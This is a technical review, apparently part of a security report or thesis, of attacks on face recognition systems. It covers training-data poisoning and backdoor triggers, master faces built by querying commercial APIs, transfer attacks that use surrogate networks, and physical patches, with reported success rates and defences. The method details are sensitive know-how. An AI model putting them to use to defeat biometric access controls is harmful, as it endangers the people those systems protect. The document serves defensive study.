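To poison a training set, an attacker typically adds the trigger to photographs of many people and labels them all as one person. The network learns to treat the trigger as the most reliable feature for recognizing that person. This is enough to attack a closed-set system, because its classification head will label a face with the trigger as that person.

In an open-set system, the person chosen in training may not be in the gallery. Poisoning only makes the network place faces with the trigger close together. In Le Roux and colleagues' main attack, an insider has to enrol with the trigger before others can pass as the insider.

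Poisoning mainly lets the attacker use a less conspicuous trigger. With a small patch, Le Roux and colleagues' backdoored network matched different people 97.8% of the time, compared with 2.9% for a similar patch on the clean network. With the pattern over the whole face, poisoning raised the rate only from 89.6% to 95.3%. The test photographs and exact patterns differed somewhat, but the contrast is too large for those differences to matter much.

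Ordinary accuracy hardly suffered. The clean network rejected 3.7% of same-person pairs without a trigger, while the one with the small-patch backdoor rejected 2.4%.

Voth, Dane and colleagues (2025), in *Effective Backdoor Learning on Open-Set Face Recognition Systems*, had found open-set networks harder to backdoor than the closed-set classifiers that, they note, most earlier studies attacked. In the supplement, they report that training the backdoor into a classification model produced a face recognition system with unreasonably high errors on clean photographs and a weak backdoor. Their method changed the training loss as well as the data, which requires control of the training process. Le Roux and colleagues succeeded with poisoned data alone, but they started from networks that already recognised faces well, which may account for some of the difference.

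Poisoning 0.05% of the training images, or 500 in a million, was enough for success rates of at least 99.5% on LFW and six other test sets. At 0.01%, the rate fell to between 0.4% and 4.2%. The network trained on batches of 1,024 images, so a poisoned image appeared in about every second batch at the higher share and about every tenth at the lower. Le Roux and colleagues suggest that at the lower share the network forgets the trigger between appearances. The share needed may therefore depend on the batch size.

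They also trained a network with an everyday object as the trigger and tested it with ten people in front of a camera. About 70% of attempts succeeded when the two photographs were taken on the same day, but only around 20% when they were taken on different days. The second figure is more relevant to a real door, where people usually enrol long before they enter.

Poisoning can also target a victim who enrolled normally. Unnervik, Otroshi Shahreza and colleagues trained FaceNet models to recognise one chosen impostor as one chosen victim when a trigger was present (*Model Pairing Using Embedding Translation for Backdoor Attack Detection*, 2024). A large trigger worked 98.7% of the time. A small one averaged 39.4%, with a spread of 43 points, so some networks learned it well and others hardly at all. Accuracy on clean photographs fell from about 86% to 84%. This attack needs no insider, but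 it works only for the chosen impostor.

### Detecting a planted trigger

Unnervik and colleagues propose running two networks side by side. A single linear layer translates one network's embedding into the other's embedding space, and the system checks whether the two agree. If only one network has the backdoor, the trigger moves its embedding but not the other's, and the similarity drops. They report that this can work even when both networks have backdoors, because an attacker would need to plant exactly the same one in each to avoid detection. Le Roux and colleagues, however, describe the method as needing at least one network known to be clean, and they note the computation it requires.

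Pairing networks is less promising against a disguised enrolment, because both networks can be clean and may produce consistent embeddings of a face with the trigger.

Other methods examine the network itself. In a thesis, Unnervik (2024) compares a suspect model's weights with the distribution found in clean models. Raj, Pal and Arora (2025), in *Identifying Physically Realizable Triggers for Backdoored Face Recognition Networks*, try to identify the object that activates a compromised network. Their method's top five guesses included the right object 74% of the time, compared with 56% for a brute-force search. Such a list would help a guard know what to look for, but it would miss about one trigger in four. Neither method would find anything wrong in a clean network whose gallery contains a disguised face.

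*BackdoorIDS* (2026) examines individual pictures, which could make it more useful at enrolment. It covers more and more of an image and tracks how the embedding changes. A visible trigger dominates the embedding, so the embedding barely changes until the trigger is covered, then shifts sharply. The method needs only the network and one image, but it was developed for general image encoders. It might also flag a disguised face on a face network with no backdoor, since the disguise also dominates the embedding, but this would need a separate test.

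*From Detection to Correction* (2025) uses a model that processes images and text together to find triggers in face images, then neutralises them with noise. It notes that some triggers are as subtle as make-up, so searching for obvious patches is not enough. Attackers are also adapting to detection. *FIDA* (2026) describes a backdoor for face encoders that evaded several of the defences tested against it while preserving the encoder's normal performance.

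A developer who trains the network can look for the backdoor as it forms, but a company that buys a finished network can't. Le Roux and colleagues found that networks trained from scratch usually learn a poisoned identity faster than a genuine one. Their defence removes the ten identities that the network learns fastest, one every 500 batches. The backdoor disappeared in all five network designs by about batch 3,000, but the defence also discarded the photographs of at least nine innocent people.

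### Controls on enrolment and model files

The simplest protection against a disguised enrolment is to have staff watch the person enrol with a bare face. In a survey for *Rethinking the Vulnerabilities of Face Recognition Systems*, users reported that supervision was rare at both enrolment and entry. The respondents were mostly university students, so the results may not apply well to banks or border agencies. Systems that let users upload or replace their own photographs are particularly exposed, because no camera operator sees the face.

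For live enrolment, the paper recommends a liveness check that requires movement, image-quality checks, and software that looks for patches. It also advises prompting people to remove face masks at entry and asking for a second factor, such as a PIN. A supervisor could also take a second, bare-faced photograph and check that it matches the new record, which should expose a record that depends mainly on a disguise.

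Image-quality checks are a weak substitute for supervision. In Le Roux and colleagues' tests, one such check passed 70% to 90% of faces with triggers. The small patch's success rate through the whole system rose from 19.8% to 51.3% when this check was added. An extra filter cannot let more of the same pictures through, so something else in the test must have changed, and the figures do not reliably measure the check's benefit.

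Retraining the network to resist shared patterns has not worked well either. In the enrolment attack paper's test on one network, the similarity between disguised faces fell at first, but then accuracy on ordinary faces declined rapidly and the similarity rose again.

Operators can also audit existing records. If the system keeps enrolment photographs, a reviewer can check them for covered faces. If it keeps only embeddings, the operator must instead check entry photographs for different people using the same identity.

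Le Roux and colleagues recommend training on many identities and limiting the number of photographs per person. In a set of a million images, a limit of 100 would keep any one identity to at most 0.01% of the images, the share at which their attack failed. An attacker who could poison several identities might get around this limit.

Buyers of a finished network need to know where its weights came from. Unnervik and colleagues list rented computing services, outside datasets, downloaded models and a malicious employee as possible entry points, and warn that a backdoor may survive further training. An attacker may not need to train anything: in *Facial Misrecognition Systems*, Zehavi and Nitzan (2023) changed only the last weight matrix to make a network treat two chosen people as one, with no trigger and almost no effect on other faces. Comparing the file's cryptographic hash, a short code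 computed from its contents, with one from the original developer would reveal such an edit, but not a backdoor that was already in the developer's file.

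## One face image that matches many people

The impersonation attacks described so far make one or many faces match a chosen person. An attacker can also look for a master face, a single image that a system accepts as many different people. With a master face, the attacker would not need a photograph of the person they impersonate, or even need to know who that person is.

### Coverage of the embedding sphere

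An image with embedding $v$ matches everyone whose embedding lies in a round patch of the sphere centred on $v$, and the threshold $t$ sets the size of the patch. The image's coverage is the share of people inside it:

$$C(v) = \Pr(e \cdot v \ge t)$$

where $e$ is the embedding of a randomly chosen person. The FMR is the average of $C(v)$ over ordinary faces. If faces were spread evenly over the sphere, every patch of the same size would hold the same share of people. Every image would then have a coverage equal to the FMR, and no image could do better than an ordinary photograph. A master face is possible only because faces are more crowded in some places than in others.

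Face embeddings are quite crowded. In *Casting the Net! Revisiting MasterFace Impersonation Attacks*, Paik, Hwang and colleagues (2026) found that ElasticFace, a newer network than FaceNet, has a false match rate (FMR) of 1 in 1,000 at a cosine similarity threshold of 0.18. ElasticFace's embeddings have 512 entries, and the cosine of two random directions in 512 dimensions has a standard deviation of $1/\sqrt{512}$, or about 0.044. If face embeddings were spread evenly, roughly 1 pair in 60,000 would reach 0.18, so the measured rate is about 60 times as high as even spacing would give.

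A slight crowding can be enough. Suppose, as a simplification, that all embeddings lean a little in one common direction, so that every pair of different people has the same small cosine similarity $s$. The direction of the average of $n$ such embeddings then has the same cosine similarity with each of them:

$$\sqrt{\frac{1+(n-1)s}{n}} \;\to\; \sqrt{s} \quad \text{as } n \text{ grows}$$

If the similarity $s$ between any two people is 0.04, no two people match at a threshold of 0.18, but an image at the centre has a similarity of 0.2 with each person and so matches them all. At a threshold of 0.21, the image would match almost nobody. Real similarities vary from pair to pair, so the drop would be less abrupt, but coverage can still fall much faster than the false match rate (FMR) as the threshold rises.

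The attacker also needs a picture whose embedding lies at such a centre, and there may not be one that looks like a face. In *Generating Master Faces for Dictionary Attacks with a Network-Assisted Latent Space Evolution*, Shmelkin, Friedlander and Wolf (2021) grouped the LFW embeddings of Dlib, a public face network, into nine clusters. About 92% of the people were within the match threshold of at least one cluster centre. When they trained a generator to turn those centres into pictures, Dlib's detector found a face in only two of the nine pictures, and the best one matched about 2% of the people.

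### An enrolled photograph that matches strangers

Amada and colleagues, at the Japanese company NEC, started from real photographs instead. In their scenario, an insider enrols a slightly altered photograph of themselves. The photograph still looks like the insider, and the system should still accept the insider, but it also accepts other people who claim the insider's identity. Unlike in the disguised enrolment in the previous section, those people don't need a disguise.

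The researchers call the altered photographs universal adversarial spoofing examples. To make one, they minimised the average distance between its embedding and those of many other people's photographs:

$$\min_{\lVert \nu \rVert_\infty \le 10/255}\ \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} \lVert e(x_A+\nu) - e(x_j) \rVert$$

Here $x_A$ is the insider's photograph, $\nu$ is the change and $x_j$ is a photograph of someone else. The change moves the embedding of the insider's photograph towards the centre of the other people's embeddings. The attacker has full access to the network but needs no photographs of the people who will later use the record. For the LFW test, the researchers altered five photographs using 3,438 images and tested them on 1,549 images of other people.

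| Network | Training loss and data | Unaltered photographs: strangers matched | Altered photographs: strangers matched |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG16 | Softmax, VGGFace | 6.3% | 34% |
| ResNet-50 | Softmax, VGGFace2 | 6.6% | 99% |
| SphereFace | SphereFace, CASIA-WebFace | 6.7% | 58% |
| InsightFace | ArcFace, MS1MV2 | 5.7% | 25% |

The altered photographs worked about as well on new people as on the images used to make the change. None of the four networks is a FaceNet, although the ResNet-50 was trained with the same loss and dataset as Sandberg's VGGFace2 model.

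The thresholds are far too lenient for a security system. Amada and colleagues set each one at the equal error rate, where the network wrongly accepts different people as often as it wrongly rejects the same person. At these thresholds, about one stranger in 16 matched an unaltered photograph. A false match rate (FMR) of 0.001 would be around 60 times as strict. Amada and colleagues do not report results at stricter thresholds, and dividing the 99% by 60 would not give a reliable estimate, because a photograph near the centre could match nearly everyone at one threshold and hardly anyone at a slightly stricter one.

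The tables also do not show how often the insider still matched the altered photograph. The insider probably still matched on the ResNet-50, since nearly everybody did. On InsightFace, altering the photograph to match many other people might have stopped it from matching the insider.

The altered photographs hardly worked on networks they had not been made for. The highest match rate was 10%, for photographs made for InsightFace and tested on SphereFace, where unaltered photographs already matched 6% to 7% of strangers.

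### The first master faces

A master face does not have to resemble the attacker, so researchers can search among artificial faces. They usually use StyleGAN, a network that generates realistic portraits, and repeatedly adjust its input to find portraits that match more people. An early paper, *Generating Master Faces for Use in Performing Wolf Attacks* (2020), reports doing this in less than a day on an ordinary computer without a graphics processor. (In biometrics, a "wolf" is someone who is unusually good at passing as other people.) The paper also reports that the faces sometimes worked on systems and people not used in the search.

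Shmelkin and colleagues tested FaceNet using an Inception-ResNet-v1 trained on CASIA-WebFace, with a threshold set for a false match rate of about 0.001. At that threshold, an ordinary face should match about 0.1% of people. One generated face matched 16.6% of 1,711 LFW people whose photographs they had not used in the search. The best of many randomly generated faces still matched 9.9%, so FaceNet's embeddings must be very unevenly spread.

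The researchers then built sets of nine faces, choosing each new face to match people the earlier ones missed. Nine faces matched 43.8% of all 5,749 people in LFW on FaceNet, 44.2% on SphereFace and 63.9% on Dlib. Nine ordinary photographs would match at most about 0.9% at an FMR of 0.001. The researchers tested the sets on the same people they used to find them, but this probably made little difference on FaceNet, since the single face also did well on new people.

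Many of the generated faces looked old. Shmelkin and colleagues suggest that white men over 60, a common group in LFW, vary less than younger men, so one face can cover more of them. A dataset with a different mix of people might therefore produce different master faces and coverage.

Nguyen, Marcel and colleagues (2021), in *Master Face Attacks on Face Recognition Systems*, also trace master faces to dense areas of the embedding space. They simulated showing the faces to a camera and found that the faces generally still matched other people.

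### Do master faces work on modern networks?

In *On the (Limited) Generalization of MasterFace Attacks*, Terhörst, Bierbaum and colleagues (2022) tested the master faces printed in the earlier papers on six newer networks, including ArcFace, MagFace and two versions of ElasticFace, using LFW and two other face collections. At an FMR of 0.001, a master face matched on average between 0.01% and 0.31% of the people in a collection. Their similarity scores resembled those of zero-effort impostors. The master faces did no better on LFW, even though their makers had used much of LFW in the search, so the change of network seems to explain the failure better than the change of test people.

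Terhörst and colleagues also calculated what share of people a master face could match in an ideal network that kept every pair of people farther apart than the threshold. With a match distance of 0.4, the best master face could match 12.5% of the people on a circle but only 7.5% on an ordinary sphere. The share keeps shrinking in higher dimensions because the number of people who fit on the sphere grows much faster than the number who fit around one point. The researchers computed this only for three to ten dimensions and extrapolated to 512, so the size of the effect is only a rough estimate. The calculation supports the view that better networks will be harder to attack, but it doesn't show that current ones are safe, because it assumes there is none of the crowding that makes master faces possible.

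The experiment on the six networks also has a limitation. The networks were newer than those attacked in the earlier papers, but the faces had also not been made for any of them, so poor transfer between networks could alone explain the result.

*Generating 2D and 3D Master Faces for Dictionary Attacks* (Friedlander, Shmelkin and Wolf, 2022) made new faces using the modern networks. Nine faces together matched 8.6% of the people in LFW on MagFace and 6.4% to 6.9% on the two ElasticFace networks. These rates are far below the 43.8% on FaceNet, but still seven to ten times what nine ordinary photographs should match at the same false match rate.

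Some of that gain comes from testing on the people used in the search. Friedlander and colleagues also tested on separate people from Racial Faces in the Wild, a more diverse collection, using thresholds at the equal error rate. Coverage on one ElasticFace network fell from 13.2% of the people used in the search to 6.2% of new people. Nine ordinary photographs could have covered up to about 2.7%, so the advantage on new people was just over twofold, compared with about fourfold on MagFace.

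Paik and colleagues write that the follow-up work found no gain over zero-effort impostors on modern systems. This is fair for attacks on an unknown network, but Friedlander and colleagues had already found a moderate gain against a known one.

### The 2026 reply

Paik and colleagues consider how an outsider could know enough about the network. Many companies rent face recognition from a provider such as Amazon or Tencent instead of building their own, and they often disclose which provider they use. Anyone can buy access to the same service and compare pictures they choose. The attack assumes that the target company uses such a service, that the attacker can identify it, and that it returns a similarity score for each comparison.

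The attacker in this scenario does not know who has enrolled, cannot see the company's stored faces and does not know its threshold. The company's system returns only "accept" or "reject" and allows between 5 and 30 tries. Queries to Amazon's face comparison service cost about $100, which the attacker pays only once because the information can be reused against any number of targets.

They tested sets of 5, 10 and 30 master faces on three open-source networks and on Amazon's service. They set the thresholds on a much larger face collection rather than on LFW's limited set of 3,000 mismatched pairs. The table shows the share of LFW faces that matched at least one master face in a set of 30.

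| FMR | ElasticFace, ordinary photographs | ElasticFace, master faces | Amazon, ordinary photographs | Amazon, master faces |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 3.09% | 12.13% | 2.92% | 5.22% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.325% | 1.685% | 0.294% | 0.817% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.050% | 0.211% | 0.041% | 0.114% |

The abstract gives an improvement of up to 9.5 times "within at most 30 authentication trials", but the 9.5 comes from a test with five trials. On ElasticFace, at a false match rate of 1 in 100,000, five master faces matched 0.076% of LFW faces and five ordinary photographs matched 0.008%.

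That figure is based on very few matches. Other LFW results in the paper rise in steps of 0.013%, which suggests a test set of about 7,700 photographs, so 0.076% would be about six photographs. The rate was lower with ten master faces, at 0.049%, though more tries should help the attacker. On CASIA-WebFace, the improvement with five tries was fourfold. The researchers also chose two of their method's settings because those settings gave the best results, which may have inflated the rates slightly. The overall gain is more reliable than the figure of 9.5, since master faces beat ordinary photographs in every combination of network, face collection, threshold and number of tries.

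Paik and colleagues also achieved some of the gain without buying access, by making 30 master faces on their own network. On ElasticFace, at an FMR of 1 in 10,000, these matched 1.18% of LFW faces, compared with 0.33% for ordinary photographs. So they transferred better than the older master faces that Terhörst and colleagues had tested. Against Amazon, the same faces matched only 0.47% of LFW faces, compared with 0.82% for faces made using Amazon's service.

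The master faces made for Amazon look like white men, but they also matched women and people of other ethnic groups. How similar faces look to a human viewer is therefore a poor guide to who is at risk.

### The risk for one account and for millions

At an FMR of 1 in 100,000, a zero-effort impostor with 30 tries has a chance of at most

$$30 \times \frac{1}{100{,}000} = 0.03\%$$

Multiplying this by 9.5 gives 0.285%. The highest rate Paik and colleagues measured with 30 tries at this FMR was 0.309%, for an ArcFace network tested on CASIA-WebFace. Ordinary photographs reached 0.040% in that test, so the improvement was 7.7-fold. On Amazon's service, the highest rate was 0.153%.

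This is still a small risk for the owner of a single account, since the attacker fails more than 99.6% of the time even at 0.309%. The best rate with five tries, 0.076%, is close to the 0.05% chance of guessing a random four-digit PIN in five tries. The risk is much higher at an FMR of 1 in 1,000, where 30 master faces opened about one account in eight on ElasticFace.

The risk varies from person to person. A person whose embedding lies in a crowded area may match one of the master faces every time, while another person never does. If an account has rejected all 30 pictures, trying them again is therefore unlikely to work.

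An attacker is more likely to succeed if any account will do. If they could try 30 pictures on each of a million accounts, they would open about 3,090 at a success rate of 0.309% per account, compared with at most 300 for a zero-effort impostor. They would need to try about 220 accounts, instead of 2,300, for an even chance of opening at least one. This is mainly a concern for services with remote login, because an attacker would need physical access to each phone to attack a million phones.

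In a system that searches a gallery, the risk grows with the gallery's size, as it does for ordinary false matches. At Amazon's rate of 0.153%, the chance of at least one match in a gallery of 1,000 independent people is 78%. A zero-effort impostor with 30 tries has about a 26% chance, which is already too high for a locked door. To keep the chance below 1%, the system could enrol only six people, or 33 if it faced only zero-effort impostors.

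All these rates are for digital pictures sent straight to the network. Paik and colleagues did not print the faces or show them to a camera, and they did not attack any company's live system. A liveness check would probably stop some of the attempts.

### Suggested defences

Paik and colleagues suggest that providers add random noise to the similarity scores they return, because small errors already make it harder to find good master faces. They did not test this defense. The noise would have to be the same each time a customer submits the same pair of images, or the customer could average it away, and small enough not to spoil legitimate comparisons. They also urge companies to be more careful about disclosing which provider they use, but this offers limited protection if an attacker can guess the provider or try several.

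For systems with a camera, *Generating Master Faces for Use in Performing Wolf Attacks* recommends software that detects presentation attacks. Shmelkin and colleagues suggest that master faces could also be used to reduce false matches. For example, an operator could generate its own set and reject any picture whose embedding lies very close to one of them, although this might also reject some genuine users in crowded areas of the embedding space.

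The tables also support two simpler measures, a lower FMR and fewer allowed tries. On Amazon's service, lowering the FMR from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100,000 cut the success rate of 30 master faces on LFW from 5.2% to 0.11%, and allowing five tries instead of 30 cut it further, to 0.046%. A limit on tries applies to each account separately, so an operator with many accounts should also check whether the same face appears in failed attempts on different accounts.

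## Attacks on models the attacker cannot inspect, and attacks worn in front of a camera

Most companies do not publish the weights of their face recognition networks. An attacker can send such a network thousands of test pictures, but the operator may notice. To attract less attention, the attacker can compute the change on a surrogate model and hope that it also fools the target. In FACESEC, attackers with no knowledge of the target used this method, and their success rate at dodging the closed-set version of FaceNet ranged from 1% to 83%. The altered picture must also work after the target crops and resizes it and, at a door or a border gate, after a camera captures it.

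### Why a change made for one network can fool another

Let $g$ be the gradient of the surrogate's similarity score with respect to the pixels, and $h$ the gradient of the target's. The attacker knows only $g$ and changes each colour value by the full bound $\epsilon$ in the direction of $g$'s sign. If the target network were exactly linear, its score would change by

$$\epsilon \sum_i h_i\, \mathrm{sign}(g_i) = (2q-1)\; \epsilon \sum_i |h_i|$$

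where $q$ is the share of colour values on which the two gradients have the same sign, with larger entries of $h$ counting for more. At $q = 1$ the attack is as strong as one with full access, and at $q = 0.5$ it does nothing.

The two networks don't have to agree very often. In the full-access tests by Yang and colleagues, a one-step impersonation of FaceNet needed a median bound of 2.14 out of 255. An attacker with a bound of 10 could therefore succeed with about a fifth of the full effect, which corresponds to a $q$ of about 0.61. This is only a rough guide, since real networks are not linear over changes of that size.

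Face networks should agree to some extent, because they learn the same task, often from photographs of the same celebrities, and so probably rely on some of the same features.

### Matching features or matching labels

An attacker can use a surrogate model in two ways. If the model still has its classification head, the attacker can alter a face to raise the logit for a person in the training set. The attacker can also ignore the head and move the altered face's embedding towards that of the target's photograph. *Towards Transferable Adversarial Attack against Deep Face Recognition* (Zhong and Deng, 2020) compares these methods, which it calls label-level and feature-level attacks.

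They trained ResNet-50 on four different face collections and used each of the resulting networks in turn as the surrogate for attacking the other three. They paired each of 100 source photographs with each of 100 target photographs, giving 10,000 pairs, none of which matched before the attack. They set the perturbation bound at 10/255 and the match threshold at a false match rate (FMR) of 0.001.

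The feature-level attack did better than the label-level attack in all 12 combinations of surrogate and target. In their multi-step versions, the two attacks had average success rates of 28% and 11%, respectively. For example, when the surrogate was trained on VGGFace2 and the target on CASIA-WebFace, the feature-level attack succeeded 66% of the time and the label-level attack 32%.

One reason is that the person the attacker wants to impersonate is usually not on the surrogate's list. Zhong and Deng's label-level attack then aims at the listed person the surrogate classifies the target as. Suppose the target's embedding has a cosine similarity of 0.4 with that person's weight vector. Even if the altered face matched the weight vector exactly, its similarity to the target would be only 0.4 on the surrogate, before any loss in transfer. Zhong and Deng also suggest that the embedding spaces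 of different face networks are more alike than their long lists of labels.

The choice of surrogate also mattered a lot. Feature-level attacks succeeded 32% to 66% of the time from the network trained on VGGFace2, 25% to 38% from the one trained on MS-Celeb-1M, and only 5% to 11% from the one trained on CASIA-WebFace. The amount of training data doesn't seem to fully explain these differences. VGGFace2 is larger than CASIA-WebFace and varies more in pose and age, but MS-Celeb-1M also has millions of images.

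### Not fitting the change to one surrogate

A change computed on a single surrogate network tends to exploit that network's quirks. Zhong and Deng tracked 100 pairs of faces during the attack. The basic method steadily reduced the distance between the altered face and the target on the surrogate, but the distance stayed much larger on three other networks.

DFANet helps attacks transfer to other models by switching off a small random share of the convolutional layers' outputs at every step, so that each step attacks a slightly different network. The altered faces end up farther from the target in the surrogate model's embedding space but closer in those of the other models. DFANet can be combined with momentum and with small random shifts, rotations and rescalings of the image.

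One target was an Inception-ResNet trained on CASIA-WebFace with softmax loss, a network similar to one of Sandberg's public FaceNet models. The table shows how often this network matched altered faces to the chosen person.

| Surrogate | Basic attack | With DFANet | With momentum and varied pictures | All combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 11.6% | 54.2% | 78.1% | 87.6% |
| SENet-50 | 15.3% | 36.6% | 78.0% | 88.4% |
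| MobileNet | 4.2% | 11.7% | 54.2% | 64.8% |

Momentum and varied pictures account for most of the gain, and DFANet adds about 10 points. Even when these methods were combined, the Inception-ResNet was the hardest target for each of the three surrogates. The combined attack transferred from ResNet-50 to SENet-50, a closely related design, 99.7% of the time.

### TALFW and the commercial services

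Zhong and Deng then used these methods to make an altered copy of LFW, released as TALFW (Transferable Adversarial LFW). They chose 4,069 of the 7,701 photographs in the standard LFW test, to cover as many pairs as possible, and added nearly invisible noise to them. TALFW uses matched pairs to test dodging and mismatched pairs to test impersonation.

They submitted the original and altered pairs to four commercial services, one comparison per pair, without using any of the answers to improve the pictures. Accuracy fell from 99.5% to 69.3% on Amazon's service, from 98.1% to 70.9% on Microsoft's, from 97.7% to 72.1% on Baidu's and from 97.0% to 73.9% on Face++. Guessing would score 50%. Combining the scores of all four services gave 72.3%, which was no better than using Face++ alone.

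The altered faces thus fooled the four commercial services, but only on between a quarter and a third of the pairs. The accuracy figure also combines dodging with impersonation and doesn't show what would happen at a strict threshold. A separate impersonation test on Face++ did use strict thresholds, and its results are much more worrying for an identity check than the TALFW scores. With three surrogates trained on MS-Celeb-1M, the altered faces matched the target 88.4% of the time at an FMR of 1 in 1,000 and 73.7% at 1 in 100,000.

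These measurements are from 2020, and the companies may well have replaced their networks since. Later researchers have tested some of the same services with other attacks. Paik and colleagues used master faces against Amazon's service in 2026. Ahmadieh and Karimian, also in 2026, sent Face++ altered faces for 100 pairs from each of two collections. They plotted the confidence scores for four attack methods but did not report what share of the scores exceeded a match threshold. Neither experiment repeats the TALFW test, so they cannot show whether the services have become more resistant to it.

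### One surrogate in many versions

DFANet varies a finished network, whereas Zhou, Yin and colleagues (2024) train new ones in *Improving the Transferability of Adversarial Attacks on Face Recognition with Diverse Parameters Augmentation*. They start one training run from a public MobileFace network and another from random weights, and save copies of the network during training. The attack then minimises the average embedding distance over all the saved copies. In a further stage, they adjust the copies' internal feature maps at each step to make the attack harder, reasoning that a change to the image that still succeeds will be more general.

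This is the method that raised success against an unseen FaceNet so sharply in the LFW test described earlier. The paper's breakdown shows where the gain came from:

| Surrogates used | Success on FaceNet |
|---|---|
| The public MobileFace alone | 7.5% |
| The public network and the final network of each training run | 33.6% |
| The same, plus copies saved during training | 67.9% |
| The same, with the harder feature maps | 90.8% |

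The half-trained copies doubled the success rate, although they were presumably worse at recognising faces than the finished ones. Variety among the surrogates seems to matter more for transfer than the quality of each.

In the same comparison DFANet reached only 11.9%, which makes the new method look nearly eight times as good. Zhong and Deng measured almost the same rate, 11.7%, for DFANet without momentum or varied pictures, when they transferred attacks from a MobileNet surrogate to an Inception-ResNet. Adding both raised the rate to 64.8%. The two papers use different faces, networks and numbers of steps, but DFANet in its strongest form would probably have come much closer to the new method.

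### FaceNet among four targets in 2026

Ahmadieh and Karimian's method, Adv-TGD, redraws the face instead of adding noise. For each pair of faces, it adapts a small part of the image generator Stable Diffusion, using three networks as surrogates and the fourth as the unseen model to attack. The loss rewards similarity to the target person and penalises traces of the original identity. A mask confines the changes to the parts of the face that matter most for recognition. Each picture takes about 88 seconds on a data-centre graphics processor.

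The table collects the impersonation results for FaceNet as an unseen target.

| Attack | Faces | FMR at threshold | Unaltered faces matched | Altered faces matched |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhou and colleagues | LFW | 0.001 | about 0.1% expected | 90.8% |
| Adv-TGD | FFHQ | 0.01 | 2.1% | 63.4% |
| Adv-TGD | CelebA-HQ | 0.01 | 0.8% | 63.4% |
| Adv-TGD | LADN | 0.01 | 0.6% | 65.7% |

LADN is a collection of faces with varied make-up, lighting and pose. Adv-TGD has the highest average over the four networks, but DiffAIM, an earlier generator-based method, did better on FaceNet in all three collections (68.2%, 64.1% and 68.4%).

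Unlike bounded noise, Adv-TGD gradually changes the jawline, eye shape and skin texture to match the target's, according to Ahmadieh and Karimian's own analysis. A network that accepts the result may therefore be responding partly to a real resemblance. The paper's image-quality scores measure how close the altered picture is to the original, not whether a human guard would still see the original person.

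### Does FaceNet stand in for newer systems?

*A Survey on Physical Adversarial Attacks against Face Recognition Systems* observes that security research tends to lag behind and concentrate on classic models. Its timeline places FaceNet in 2015, several years before ArcFace and MagFace. FaceNet remains useful to researchers because its weights are free and they can compare their results with those in earlier papers. But an attack's success rate on FaceNet can overstate or understate how well it would work on a newer system.

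Nine master faces matched 43.8% of the people in LFW on FaceNet but under 9% on newer networks, so the FaceNet figure greatly overstated the risk to those networks. For transfer attacks, the FaceNet figure may well be too low. Attackers often use residual networks without Inception blocks as surrogates, and a change computed on one of these transfers best to similar networks. In Zhong and Deng's tests, the basic attack from ResNet-50 succeeded 40% of the time on SENet-50 and 12% of the time on the Inception-ResNet. If a company's network resembles the attacker's surrogates more than FaceNet does, the FaceNet figure understates its risk.

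FaceNet is not consistently harder or easier to attack than other old networks. Adv-TGD succeeded 63% of the time on FaceNet and about 90% on IR152, a deep residual network. Zhou and colleagues found the reverse, with 91% on FaceNet and 68% on IR152. The ranking therefore depends on the attack and the surrogate, and I would not expect any correction factor to convert a FaceNet result into an estimate for another system.

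### When the target crops the face differently

Transfer experiments usually vary the network and keep the preprocessing fixed. *Investigating Adversarial Robustness against Preprocessing used in Blackbox Face Recognition* (Croft, Du and colleagues, 2025) instead varied the preprocessing and kept the network fixed. The attacker knew the network, an ArcFace model, but not which of seven face detectors the system used to crop the picture. The researchers ran three dodging attacks on 3,000 CelebA-HQ photographs of 300 people.

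When attacker and system used the same detector, at least 99% of the altered photographs escaped recognition. When they used different detectors, the rate fell as low as 22%. Photographs altered for MTCNN, the detector that the public FaceNet versions use, still escaped 98% to 99% of the time when the system used RetinaFace or YOLO, whose crops are similar, but only 66% to 84% of the time when it used OpenCV's detector.

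The worst figures may be partly due to the thresholds, which Croft and colleagues set separately for each system. When the LowKey attack was computed with MTCNN and tested against a system with the Dlib detector, the altered photographs had an average similarity of 0.33 to other photographs of the same person, and 96% escaped. Against a system with OpenCV, only 66% escaped, even though the attack had moved the embeddings farther from those of the person's other photographs, to an average similarity of 0.18. All the lowest success rates are for OpenCV systems, so the 78-point loss does not measure only how badly the crops disagreed.

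The resizing method hardly mattered, except that one attack computed with nearest-neighbour resizing (which copies the closest pixel) barely changed the embedding under any resizing method, even nearest-neighbour.

Even when the attacker knows the detector, the altered pixels can shift the box it draws around the face, which can weaken the attack. The boxes before and after the change overlapped by about 93%. With LowKey, that small shift raised the similarity between the altered and original photograph from −0.58 to −0.30. Zhong and Deng had reported that their noise did not affect face detection, but a detector can still find a face while drawing a slightly different box around it.

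An attacker who does not know how a system crops faces can compute the change over several detectors at once. This raised LowKey's success rate against OpenCV from 66% to 90%, so an unknown cropping method makes an attack harder but does not reliably stop it.

These results are all for dodging at a lenient FMR of 0.05. A stricter threshold would make dodging easier. A mismatched crop might hinder impersonation more than dodging, because the altered face's embedding has to land near one particular target instead of just moving away from the original. The experiment did not test this.

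### From pixels to a real face

The survey draws the line between digital and physical attacks at the camera. A digital attack alters the picture after the camera has taken it, while a physical attack alters what the camera sees. Noise over the whole image belongs on the digital side. An attacker standing at a door cannot change the background, and faint noise is hard to print and photograph accurately. (An injection attack, which replaces the camera's data, avoids the problem.)

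Physical attacks therefore make larger changes to a small area, using stickers, accessories, infrared or visible light. Researchers often start by simulating the object on a stored photograph. With $x$ for the photograph, $p$ for the pattern and $M$ for a mask that is 1 where the object covers the face and 0 elsewhere, the simulated picture is

$$x^{adv} = (1-M)\, x + M\, p$$

In this formula the object has exactly the computed colours, sits exactly where it should and casts no shadow. None of this holds for a real object. Printing and lighting change $p$. Turning the head changes both $p$ and $M$, and the usual alignment step corrects a tilted head but not a turned one. Distance removes detail. If a face is only 80 pixels wide in the camera's picture, enlarging it to FaceNet's input width of 160 pixels does not restore the finer parts of a pattern.

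Success with a simulated object is therefore not evidence of success with a real one. FACESEC's glasses, stickers and masks were digital edits, and so were SAP-DIFF's patches on LFW faces. Any result on LFW photographs is digital in this sense, because researchers cannot rephotograph the people in them wearing real glasses.

The 2016 paper *Accessorize to a Crime*, by Sharif and colleagues, is the usual starting point for attacks with real objects. Its attack altered only the frames of a pair of glasses. Zhong and Deng describe it as the first gradient-based attack on deep face models and note that it achieved both dodging and impersonation physically. The experiment showed that a computed pattern can still work when captured by a camera. Because the attacker had full access to the network, it did not show that the pattern would also transfer to an unknown one.

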